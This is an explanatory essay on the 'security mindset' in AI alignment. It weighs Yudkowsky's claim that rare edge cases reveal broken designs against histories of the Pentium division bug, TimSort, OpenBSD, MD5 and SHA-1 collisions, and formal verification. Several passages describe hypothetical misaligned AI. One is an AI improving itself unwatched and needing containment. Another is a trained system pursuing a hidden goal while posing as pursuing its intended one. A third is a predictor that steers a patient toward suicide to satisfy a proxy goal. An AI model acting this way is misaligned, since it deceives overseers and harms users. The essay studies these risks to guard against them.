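# The security mindset in AI alignment: rare failures, strong optimisation and fixing flaws in advance

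## The argument and its origins in computer security

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers have adopted the security mindset, a way of thinking from computer security. They ask what could make a system fail, and they remove doubtful assumptions from a design instead of guessing which ones will matter. In alignment, this approach has led to an unusually strict standard. Researchers who apply it treat a strange, improbable failure as proof that a design is wrong, even if nobody expects that failure ever to occur.

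Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, states the standard in *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital. Arbital was a website for explanatory articles, mostly on mathematics and AI alignment. He writes that security specialists worry about a small flaw because an attacker may combine it with others. Alignment researchers have a slightly different reason. They fear "the weird special case that breaks our algorithm" because it shows that they have the wrong algorithm. They also fear that an AI "optimizing to a superhuman degree" could expose the mistake in a way they were not clever enough to foresee.

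The Arbital page has no creation date. LessWrong, the discussion forum that later took over Arbital's alignment articles, keeps a copy, Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017), listed as last updated on 4 August 2017. The forum's introduction to the collection, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, dates these articles to roughly 2015 to 2017. The argument therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with idealised designs such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent, rather than working products.

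A special case, or edge case, is a rare input or situation in which a design does something its designer did not intend. A theoretical flaw is one that someone has shown by argument or proof but that has not yet caused harm in use. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search through many options selects for high scores on some measure. That measure is often a proxy objective, a measurable target that designers use in place of what they really want.

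An example in MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* combines these ideas. Viliam Bur pointed out how a seemingly safe AI could fail if it only makes predictions, answers only in text, and picks whichever answer it predicts will achieve the user's stated goal. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will respond by suicide, which would get rid of the disease for free. The exchange doesn't have to be likely to show that "the disease is gone" was only a proxy for what the patient wanted, and that a system that searches harder among possible answers has more chances to find others like this one.

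### The four steps

Yudkowsky does not number his argument, but it runs as follows.

1. A special case shows that the designer's model of the system is false. The designer believed that the design always stays within certain bounds, and here is a situation in which it does not.
2. Strong optimisation reaches cases that chance would not. A state so rare that ordinary use would never produce it can still turn up if something is searching for states of that kind.
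3. The designer cannot foresee which cases the search will reach. A list of the "practical" dangers is only as good as the imagination of the person who draws it up, and the search may be better at finding options than that person is.
4. Designers should therefore fix theoretical flaws now, and not rely on their own judgement of which ones are likely to matter.

The first step is logically sound, since a single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs. But Yudkowsky's claim that an exotic failure "always means the underlying design is broken" goes further than the logic supports. A counterexample can also come from a coding mistake that a programmer can fix in a few lines without changing the design.

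In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from November 2017, Yudkowsky separates optimisation from malice. He argues that secure software is hard to build less because of the adversary than because of "the optimization part", in which a systematic force selects for particular outcomes and so drives pieces of the system into states their programmer never imagined. He supports this with a calculation about rare inputs. The argument can therefore be extended from computer security, where the selecting force is a hacker, to alignment, where it is the AI's own search for whatever scores well and nobody has to intend harm.

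The fourth step is a recommendation, and it follows from the first three only if misjudging a flaw would be worse than spending the effort to fix it. That premise came from computer security.

### From ant farms to space probes

The name "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In his essay *The Security Mindset*, posted on 25 March 2008, he writes that security people think about how to make things fail, while engineers think about how to make them work. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card where the buyer wrote the address the company should mail them to. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership.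 He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

But Schneier asks less of designers than Yudkowsky does. One of his examples is a car dealership that handed a customer her car after she gave only her last name. A student described the weakness and discussed whether it made sense for the dealership to tolerate it. Schneier treats that second question as a matter for people who know the trade. He thinks the important thing is to notice the weakness and question it, and he does not say that the dealership must fix it.

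Within a week, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a stricter rule. In Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, he notes that even Schneier could name no terrible consequence of misdirected ants. Felten thinks a security specialist will be irritated anyway. He calls such cases "harmless failures", meaning that an adversary can make something odd happen without doing direct damage. He considers them bad hygiene because a clever adversary can combine several of them into something dangerous.

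Felten's example is a story then in the news. Companies that sent automatic email, such as an airline's notice of a delayed flight, often gave it a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. A man registered the domain and received everything that came back, including bounced copies of the original messages, some of which contained bank statements or site information about military bases in Iraq. Felten says the companies could have avoided this in two ways. They could have thought hard about what mail might go to that address and realised that some of it was sensitive, or they could have decided on principle to avoid even a harmless-looking failure. He writes that the first way works if the designer is clever enough, but the second always works. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in both of his pieces, and the fourth step comes directly from it.

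One of Felten's readers doubted his account of what went wrong. The reader suggested that the companies had probably never judged the failure harmless, because it had not occurred to them that people or machines would reply to mail when told not to. If so, a rule about known harmless failures would not have helped, because the companies did not know about this one. Another reader mentioned RFC 2606, an internet standards document that sets aside domain names which nobody can register. This supports Felten's case, because it means the safe choice would have taken almost no effort.

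Yudkowsky's main example of an organisation that follows the rule is OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security. He says that the project treats any bug that causes a crash, however exotic, as if it were a security flaw, because a crash shows that the code does not stay within its bounds. OpenBSD's account of its security work supports his description of the working method. It describes a team of six to twelve auditors who have gone through the critical components file by file since the summer of 1996. They look for basic software bugs more than for security holes, and they try to fix each bug whether or not anyone has shown that an attacker could use it. A slide from a project talk, OpenBSD's *Code Audited for Errors*, summarises the policy as "Not worth deciding if a bug is exploitable or not". Some of the bugs they fixed turned out months later to have been exploitable.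 In other cases, an attack that combined several failures, each harmless alone, as Felten describes, could not fully succeed because the auditors had already fixed one of them.

However, OpenBSD does decide whether a bug is a security issue when it issues patches for versions already in use. Its published patch list separates security fixes from reliability fixes, and several crash bugs are listed as reliability fixes. One of them, from April 2026, let a malicious server trigger an error that normally crashes a program. A better-known case dates from March 2026. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. OpenBSD (2026) stated in its notice that certain invalid network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system, and according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* the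 project filed the patch as a reliability fix. The OpenBSD developer Alexander Bluhm listed the distinction between security issues and regular bug fixes as a topic in the programme for a conference talk in September 2026, *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* (2026).

So Yudkowsky describes the auditors correctly but overstates the policy. The auditors fix every bug they find because, by OpenBSD's estimate, coding and releasing a proper security fix takes about an hour, which is less time than arguing about the bug would take. The team doesn't have time to prepare patches for every older release, so there the developers rank flaws by how much they matter. The method is also limited because auditors can only fix the bugs they find, and none of them had found the 27-year-old bug. After Claude Mythos Preview found it, the developers fixed it with three lines of code, by heise online's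 count. Such a small fix is hard to reconcile with the idea that a special case always condemns the whole design.

The space probe example is weaker support for the argument. Yudkowsky notes that NASA faces no intelligent enemy but builds systems that have to work on the first try. He says that if its engineers learned a probe's operating system would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix the fault rather than reply that no such alignment will happen during the mission. He invented this scenario and cites no NASA standard or actual mission to support it. The claim may well be true of some NASA software, but it is unverified and serves only as an illustration. He does limit its scope, allowing that the maker of a word processor might reasonably wait for a customer to complain.

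If an organisation with no enemies needs the same habit, the habit may not be unique to security. Readers made this point to both Schneier and Felten, saying that good engineers think about failure all the time. One added that, over a few billion events, chance produces more devious failures than any human adversary does. Pat Cahalan, commenting on Schneier's essay, made a more useful distinction. Engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that changes the density of the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that somebody has arranged. Cahalan also thought that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer, since natural accidents can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones.

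A reader of Felten's gave an example of how far apart the two kinds can be. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. A programmer may not check whether the string already occurs inside the attachment, because the chance is practically nil; the reader put it at 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>. But if the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone looking for this flaw who knows those values can predict the string and write a file that contains it. The odds may then be something like 1 in 100.

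Yudkowsky uses terms from mathematical logic as a metaphor for the contrast. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach. A long run of failed attacks is evidence that the next one will fail, but it doesn't prove it.

### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two halves. The half he considers easier, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine particular attacks, including strange ones, and block each in turn. The harder half is to guard against mistakes in one's own assumptions. In his dialogue, Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist, discuss a password file to illustrate the difference.

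A computer has to check the passwords its users type, so the simplest design stores them in a file. An ordinary paranoid sees that an attacker might read the file and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is also somewhere on the machine, where the attacker can look for it. Amber could encrypt that key, hide a second key elsewhere, and continue up to seven keys. Coral answers that the seven obstacles are not independent. An attacker who has reached the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which would expose the other keys too. Worse, every hiding place needs its own special code, any of which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

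The deeper solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the machine hashes it and compares the result with the stored value. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the system will accept. Coral prefers this design because, unlike the first, it is safe even if somebody can read the disk, though she would still protect the disk as a second line of defence. She would also "salt" the hash. In Yudkowsky's Arbital version, a user has chosen the weak password "rainbow", and the system hashes "Q4bLrainbow" instead, which makes an attacker's ready-made table of hashes for common passwords useless. The system is still not invulnerable, because somebody might read a password out of memory just after the user enters it.

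Arbital has a companion story about a builder who doesn't hash the password because his machine stands in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys. He has a mathematical proof that his program performs its one dangerous action only after it receives the right password, and that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer tells him that the password will probably be easy to extract. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. With a million guesses, an attacker can measure the difference and go on to the second letter. The builder's proof covered the content of the replies but not their timing. Hashing the password or limiting the rate of guesses would have made the leak harder to exploit, and a programmer might have done either without having heard of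 timing attacks. The best argument for removing assumptions is that the protection can extend to attacks that nobody on the team has thought of.

Yudkowsky applies the lesson to AI by recounting a conversation about how to measure the rate at which an AI improves itself, so that it would not get far overnight with no human watching. The other person thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that guessing the speed should not be the designer's job, and that code is wrong if it will hurt people should a certain speed turn out to be possible. He would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. For the same reason, he would let the system use only methods that an operator has approved, since an operator who has to forbid dangerous methods may not react in time.

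The safeguard resembles the hashed password file in that both designs drop an assumption, one about who can read a disk and the other about how fast an AI can improve. But a one-way hash is a standard tool, and Yudkowsky names no equivalent for measuring "improvement" in an AI. Any such measure would itself be a proxy for what the operator cares about. He grants that the safeguard might fail through some other mistake and considers that a better problem to have.

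### A field that tries not to have an enemy

Attackers of computer systems exist whatever the designer does, so the designer tries to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. By contrast, the only opponent alignment researchers have in view is an AI that their own field might build. Yudkowsky writes that if everything goes right, the AI is not an adversary at all.

He therefore thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to do harm or disable other safety measures. A concrete bunker laced with explosives may be a sensible backup, but he would not rely on it, because he doubts that people could contain something as far beyond them as they are beyond mice. So he judges a design by what the AI would do if nothing limited its knowledge or power. In his view, a system that is harmless only because it has not yet found a way to do harm is already running a search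 that nobody should have programmed. Low odds of success do not excuse that search, just as they did not in the case of the probe and the planets.

A commenter on the Arbital page objected that this blends two worries. In the first, people optimise a system for some target X, get X, and regret it because X was a bad proxy. In the second, they optimise for X and get a system that pursues something else, Y, which happened to correlate with X during training. The commenter found it easy to defend the advice to assume that a maximiser might maximise really well, but thought the advice to assume that any impressive result of training might be a malicious superintelligence was far more speculative and was asserted on the page without a defence. A reply in the thread gave the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures with no explicit drive towards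 it. The reply added that an AI pursuing Y might pass itself off as pursuing X, which would put a designer who has closed the known gaps between the two in much the same position as a programmer who has patched the known holes. The analogy is reasonable, but it shows only that the second worry would call for the same caution if it came true. The four steps do not depend on the second worry, because they need only a strong search and a flawed target, and both are present in the first.

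Another commenter in the thread, who described their disagreement with MIRI as relatively mild, disputed the fourth step. They argued that existing approaches to controlling AI have several serious problems. Some would probably make an approach unworkable, for instance by making AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run. Others mainly trouble people with a security mindset. In the commenter's view, work on the second group takes time away from the first, so reducing one risk of failure leaves more of the other. Putting the second group first would be justified only if those flaws were shown to be fatal if left alone, or else more likely or easier to fix than the rest. The commenter had seen attempts to show this, but no successful ones, and most relied on forecasts of very rapid AI progress that seemed implausible. They guessed that early cryptographers, too, would have done well to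 find a workable system first and become conservative later.

MIRI concedes part of this. *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* warns against being "infinitely skeptical" of results that may help, and tells researchers to think in probabilities. OpenBSD's auditors could ignore probabilities because a proper fix took them about an hour. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long it would take to fix a flaw in an AI's goals. A researcher who cannot fix every flaw still has to ask which ones are likely to matter, but under the fourth step designers are supposed to set that question aside.

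## What became of rare flaws in software and cryptography

Yudkowsky's argument starts by treating a special case as evidence that the designer's model of a system is false. Programmers and cryptographers have decades of records of rare flaws, which can be used to test that claim. For each flaw, it matters how improbable the failure was, what mistake caused it, and whether the repair blocked one case or changed the design.

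### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, was computing the reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave an inaccurate answer, and the error usually appeared only in the ninth or tenth digit.

The Pentium divided faster than its predecessor because it produced two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. It looked up these digits in a table with 2,048 cells, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. A later step can correct a slightly wrong entry with a negative digit, but it cannot correct a 0 where the table should hold a 2. Ken Shirriff, who read the table off the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found 16 such cells. Eleven of them are never used, because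 of a coincidence in how the rest of the table is filled. A division reaches the other five only after several unlucky intermediate results in a row.

Engineers still disagree about how the cells came to be empty. Intel blamed a script that dropped some entries while copying the table into the hardware, an error that would reveal little about the design. Shirriff rejects this explanation because the empty cells follow a mathematical line. To save time, the circuit uses a form of addition that can make the remainder look slightly smaller than it is, so Intel's engineers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by one cell. By his account, they also lowered one that should have stayed where it was. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this mistake. Willamette University's *The Pentium Problem* mentions a third explanation, that somebody wrongly proved the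 division method would never use those entries. Shirriff has the most direct evidence, and if he is right, the designers had misunderstood the arithmetic.

The chip's built-in test for the table checked that the cells held the values Intel intended, but those values were wrong. Pratt observes that, more generally, people who believe part of a system is unreachable will not write a test that reaches it.

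Shirriff found that Intel had fixed the bug in the corrected chip by putting a 2 in every unused cell of the table. Press reports at the time had said that Intel added the five missing entries. Filling every unused cell removed the boundary where the mistake had been, and the new table needed about a third less circuitry because its regions no longer had jagged edges. Like the hashed password file, the repair simplified the design and removed an assumption, here about which cells a division could reach.

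Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often the flaw would affect a spreadsheet user. Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely and that a user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that this user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) put the interval at 24 days. The numbers being divided account for a factor of about 90 in the difference. Errors require a divisor with a long string of ones in its binary form, and ordinary decimal arithmetic produces such divisors much more often than chance would. For example, subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 gives a result that is not quite 3 and has this pattern. The remaining factor of about 4,200 comes from IBM's assumption that a user recalculates spreadsheets for 15 minutes a day at about 5,000 divisions a second.

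In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article for the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, Gwennap called IBM's reasoning "transparently fallacious", because a recalculated spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a division that came out right once will come out right again. He also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. But he did not side entirely with Intel, since engineers whose programs perform 100 million divisions a day could expect an error about every three months, with no warning. Pratt found a much higher error rate for one unfavourable kind of data. When he divided small whole numbers from which he had subtracted a millionth, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million.

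The figure of "one in nine billion" applied to random inputs, and no user's inputs are random. A designer who dismisses a flaw as too rare is making a second assumption, about the inputs people will give the system, and that assumption may be no sounder than the first.

Still, the practical harm seems to have been very small. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematics program Mathematica, found no "natural occurrence" of the bug in its large collection of tests. Shirriff thinks Nicely was the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. Intel lost $475 million because it first asked customers to show that they needed an accurate chip and then, after a public outcry and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers, offered to replace all the flawed chips.

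### TimSort and its stack

Tim Peters designed the sorting method TimSort for the Python programming language in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. In 2015 they and their colleagues announced that TimSort contained an error, which they had found when they tried to prove the Java version correct and could not complete the proof.

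TimSort cuts a list into runs, stretches that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps a stack of the lengths of the runs still to be merged. The program is supposed to maintain an invariant, a property that always holds: each run on the stack is longer than the next two above it combined. If it does, the lengths grow so fast towards the bottom that even a huge list needs only a few dozen places on the stack. Java's programmers relied on this when they decided how much memory to reserve for the stack.

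But after each merge the program checked only the top three runs. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the stack holds runs of 92, 28, 20, 6 and 4 items, and a run of 8 arrives. The program merges the 6 and the 4 into a run of 10. The top three runs are now 20, 10 and 8, which satisfy the rule, so it stops. But the next run down, 28, is less than 20 plus 10, which breaks the rule. If this happens often enough, more runs pile up than Java has reserved room for, and the program crashes.

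Very few lists do this. In Java, a list needed at least about 67 million items, in a contrived order, to overflow the largest stack size. Python reserved more room, and Sturla Molden pointed out on a Python mailing list (*Bug in timsort!?*, 2015) that the failure there needed more than 2<sup>49</sup> items, which would fill over 4,096 terabytes of memory. Python's developers still fixed the flaw by having the program check a fourth run, as de Gouw and his colleagues had proposed.

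Java's developers tried to keep the old design by enlarging its stack. An earlier crash report, OpenJDK's *JDK 8011944*, had suggested checking one more run and warned that it was otherwise "not easy to prove how much space would suffice". The developers increased one of the stack sizes instead. The 2015 work showed that this did not cover every case, and in OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015) they raised the largest size from 40 to 49. One reviewer asked whether they had considered restoring the invariant, and another asked how they knew that 49 was big enough.

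The number was too small. It rested on a lemma that de Gouw and his colleagues had proved by hand, which stated that two neighbouring runs could never both break the rule. Auger and colleagues found a sequence of nine runs that leaves two neighbours breaking it, and traced the error to an unjustified inequality in the proof. They then built a list that needed 50 places. In their report, OpenJDK's *JDK 8203864*, they said real data were very unlikely to cause the crash but asked the developers to change the algorithm. OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* lists the problem as fixed for version 11.0.1, and Java's sort now checks the fourth run too.

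TimSort is good evidence for removing a doubtful assumption rather than estimating how much damage it can do. Each new stack size depended on another difficult calculation, while the redesign added one condition to one line of the program. That line corrected a false belief about the whole algorithm, so the length of a repair is a poor guide to how fundamental the error was. OpenBSD's three-line fix therefore did not prove that its underlying design was sound.

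One contributor to *Bug in timsort!?* said that the algorithm was correct and only particular implementations had failed. This is partly right, since even the old version sorted every list correctly if it had enough room for its stack. The error was in a claim about the stack. Python and Java both relied on that claim to reserve a fixed amount of room, but Python left such a wide margin that no real list could use it up. Another of Java's sorting programs contained a false statement that did not affect its results. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, by Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, reports that an invariant written in the program's source code does not hold, but that the program is still correct.

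### MD5 and SHA-1

Unlike the Pentium and TimSort, cryptographic hash functions have opponents who look for bad inputs. A password file relies on nobody being able to run the function backwards, but digital signatures rely on nobody being able to find a collision, which is a pair of files with the same hash. A signer signs only the hash, so a signature on one file is equally valid for the other.

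Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Its output is 128 bits long, so the odds that two unrelated files have the same hash are 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion. At those odds, such a match, called a collision, will never happen by accident. In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's compression function, which processes each block of a message. He had chosen the function's starting value himself, whereas MD5 fixes it, so he did not yet have two files with the same MD5 hash. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company Rivest had co-founded, advised against MD5 for new uses that needed collision resistance, but saw no urgent need to replace it where people already used it.

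Eight years later, in 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented a collision in the full function, between two messages of 128 bytes. Even this looked hard to exploit, because the colliding files could differ only in one short stretch of random-looking bytes. Two years later Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger devised a chosen-prefix collision, in which each file can begin with whatever the attacker likes. In *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues (2009) reduced the work of finding an ordinary collision to about 2<sup>16</sup> runs of the compression function, compared with around 2<sup>64</sup> for a brute-force search. In their slides for the paper, they give the time as less than a second on one core of a PC.

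The same team had already shown what a chosen-prefix collision could do. A browser trusts a website if a recognised certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had forged a certificate for an authority of their own. They bought an ordinary website certificate from a company that still used MD5 and copied its signature onto a second certificate, which they had built to collide with the first. The forged certificate could have let them vouch for a fake copy of any secure website. They backdated it so that it had already expired and nobody could misuse it.

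To prepare the collision, they had to guess the serial number and time that the company would write into the certificate it sold them. They could do this because the company numbered its certificates in sequence. A predictable serial number is an example of what Felten calls a harmless failure. It was useless to an attacker until combined with a weak hash, and random serial numbers would have blocked this forgery even if the company had kept using MD5.

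VeriSign, which owned the authority, and Microsoft had both responded by the next day. But Microsoft kept signing certificates with MD5 in a licensing service for business customers. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to turn one of Microsoft's licensing certificates into one that made their program look like a genuine Windows update. The *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed Western officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used a chosen-prefix method different from the published ones.

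The first public warning therefore came twelve years before a public demonstration of serious harm and sixteen years before anyone discovered a real attack. For most of that time, a reasonable person could have called the danger theoretical. The warning did not help the part of Microsoft that had overlooked its own use of MD5.

SHA-1, a stronger relative with a 160-bit output, was already being phased out when the first collision was published. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find collisions in about 2<sup>69</sup> operations, against 2<sup>80</sup> for brute force. That was still impractical at the time. The American standards agency NIST told federal agencies to plan their move away from SHA-1 for signatures, and certificate authorities stopped issuing new SHA-1 certificates for public websites at the start of 2016. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting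 the old ones in January 2017. On 23 February Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2<sup>63</sup> operations, which they compared to 6,500 years of work for a single processor followed by 110 years for a single graphics chip.

Browser makers had twelve years' warning and were ready about a month before the announcement. Others were less prepared. Shortly after the announcement, an engineer added the two PDFs to the code repository of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, to test for the problem. The repository's version-control system, which used SHA-1 to recognise duplicate files, then stopped working properly.

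Both functions had to be replaced, since nobody knows how to patch a hash function against collisions one at a time. It is less clear how far the weakness extends to related designs. Most systems moved to SHA-2, which has a similar design. In 2007 NIST opened a competition for a successor built on different principles, in case the attacks extended to SHA-2. By the time it published the winner as SHA-3 in 2015, nobody had broken SHA-2, so the general design had held up with a larger security margin.

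### How many flaws ever matter

People remember these cases because the flaws had consequences. The Pentium bug was one of 21 errata on Intel's 1995 list for the chip, and few people outside Intel could name another. Shirriff notes that the error had just the right frequency to become famous. Intel would have caught a more common error before selling the chip, and customers would not have noticed a much rarer one. A history of famous bugs therefore covers mostly flaws within this narrow range of frequency and leaves out those that nobody ever encountered.

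Some flaws found in cryptography have also had no practical consequences. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on the full version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. It reduces the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2<sup>128</sup> operations to about 2<sup>126</sup>. This makes the cipher measurably weaker than its designers intended, but the attack still required far too much computation to carry out, and AES stayed in use. In 1996 an outsider could not easily have told whether Dobbertin's result would lead to a practical attack or remain theoretical like this one.

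Most published software vulnerabilities have never been seen in an attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use each one. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by the system's developers, Jay Jacobs and colleagues, reported evidence of attempted exploitation for 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. In 2024 the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and FIRST, the association that runs the system, put the share at about 6%.

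The true share of flaws that attackers use is probably higher. Most of the evidence comes from sensors that recognise known attacks, so a careful intruder who uses a flaw against a few targets may never appear in the data. The Flame malware went unnoticed for at least two years. Repair may also partly explain the low rate, since attackers have less reason to use a flaw that most of their targets have fixed. Both counts predate Claude Mythos Preview, which found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. If finding and using flaws becomes easier, attackers may use more of them.

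A different bias works in the opposite direction, because somebody has already judged each published vulnerability to be a security problem. Crashes and oddities that are never published as vulnerabilities, including most of what Felten calls harmless failures, presumably lead to attacks even less often.

The first step is a claim about the designer's understanding and does not predict harm, so the count does not refute it. A vulnerability that nobody exploits still shows that the program does something its designers did not intend. The figures do weaken the inference from "the model is false" to "this flaw needs fixing first". Companies can repair only some of their flaws, and about one in sixteen will ever attract an attacker, so it is very useful to estimate which ones are dangerous. The prediction system exists for that reason.

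This carries over only partly to flaws in a design. Attackers can ignore most vulnerabilities because they need only one that works, and they tend to choose those that are easy to exploit and reliable. The percentage therefore reflects which flaws were convenient as well as which were usable. The flaw in MD5 was only one of many known weaknesses, but a large part of the internet's system of trust depended on MD5.

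### Proof in advance

A failed proof exposed the flaw in TimSort, so the obvious remedy is to prove programs correct before anyone uses them. Pratt warned that proofs checked by hand can do more harm than good because they make people feel that further checking is unnecessary, and the false lemma about Java's stack supports his warning. In formal verification, a computer checks the proof instead. De Gouw and de Boer's formal proof for the repaired TimSort took more than two million inference steps and several thousand manual interventions. Such a proof covers only the properties that the person writing it chooses to state. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) lists several properties worth proving about a C version, including that it sorts correctly, and concentrates on the stack invariant.

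*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) gives strong evidence for the value of proof in preventing software flaws. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. These compilers included CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve the program's meaning. The researchers found no wrong-code errors in those stages after about six years of processor time.

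The errors found in CompCert were outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and had not yet been verified. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof was valid only for a processor without that limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject any number that was too large. It did, so these errors did not produce a faulty program without warning.

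In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols, which are notoriously easy to get wrong. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, Chapar, a network packet that arrived twice could make the stored data inconsistent, because the proof assumed that the network would not duplicate messages.

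In both studies, the proved parts held up better than ordinary testing would suggest, and the failures clustered where the proofs relied on assumptions. This helps designers, because the assumptions of a machine-checked proof are written down and testers can go through them. Fonseca and colleagues suggested doing this and built tools to test the connecting layer.

Wi-Fi's security protocol had a gap that was harder to see because it involved an assumption nobody had listed. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side knows who the other is. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium, described how to defeat the encryption anyway.

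The device installs the key and starts using it when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, and the Wi-Fi standard required the device to install the same key a second time. That resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. An attacker who blocks the device's reply can force a reset and then use the repeated values to decrypt some of the traffic. The key remains secret and both sides are who they claim to be, so everything that He and colleagues proved is still true, but their model did not include the installation of the key. Windows and Apple's iOS avoided the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard. Other devices needed a small software update that stops them from reinstalling a key they already use, and the handshake did not change.

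## Thought experiments on idealised AI designs

The flaws in TimSort and MD5 were in programs that people could run and inspect, but nobody had built the advanced AI that worried Yudkowsky. Alignment theorists instead looked for special cases by taking a precisely specified design, imagining it running with unlimited ability, and asking which action would score highest on its objective.

According to Arbital, new researchers at MIRI practised this kind of thought experiment. They had to write a simple program that would do something useful on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. If they couldn't think of one, they could write a program that would destroy the world instead. Senior staff then argued about what the program would really do. The first lesson was that simple programs often don't do what their authors think they do.

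Yudkowsky has two reasons for working with simple, formal designs. One is that extra complexity can weaken a system. The German Enigma cipher machine sent each letter through a series of rotating wheels, and its makers later added a reflector that sent the signal back through them. This made the cipher more complicated, but it meant no letter was ever encrypted as itself, which was very useful to codebreakers. His other reason is that someone with a vague proposal can answer any criticism by saying they meant something else. With a formal design, everyone can check what follows from it.

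### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a number, its reward. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then follows the plan with the highest expected total reward. In simplified notation, it chooses the plan π that maximises

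V(π) = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> R(π, q)

Here q runs over the programs that fit the agent's history, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward that the plan π would collect, up to some final step, in the world that q describes. AIXI is a definition of perfect reward-seeking, but no real computer can carry out the calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

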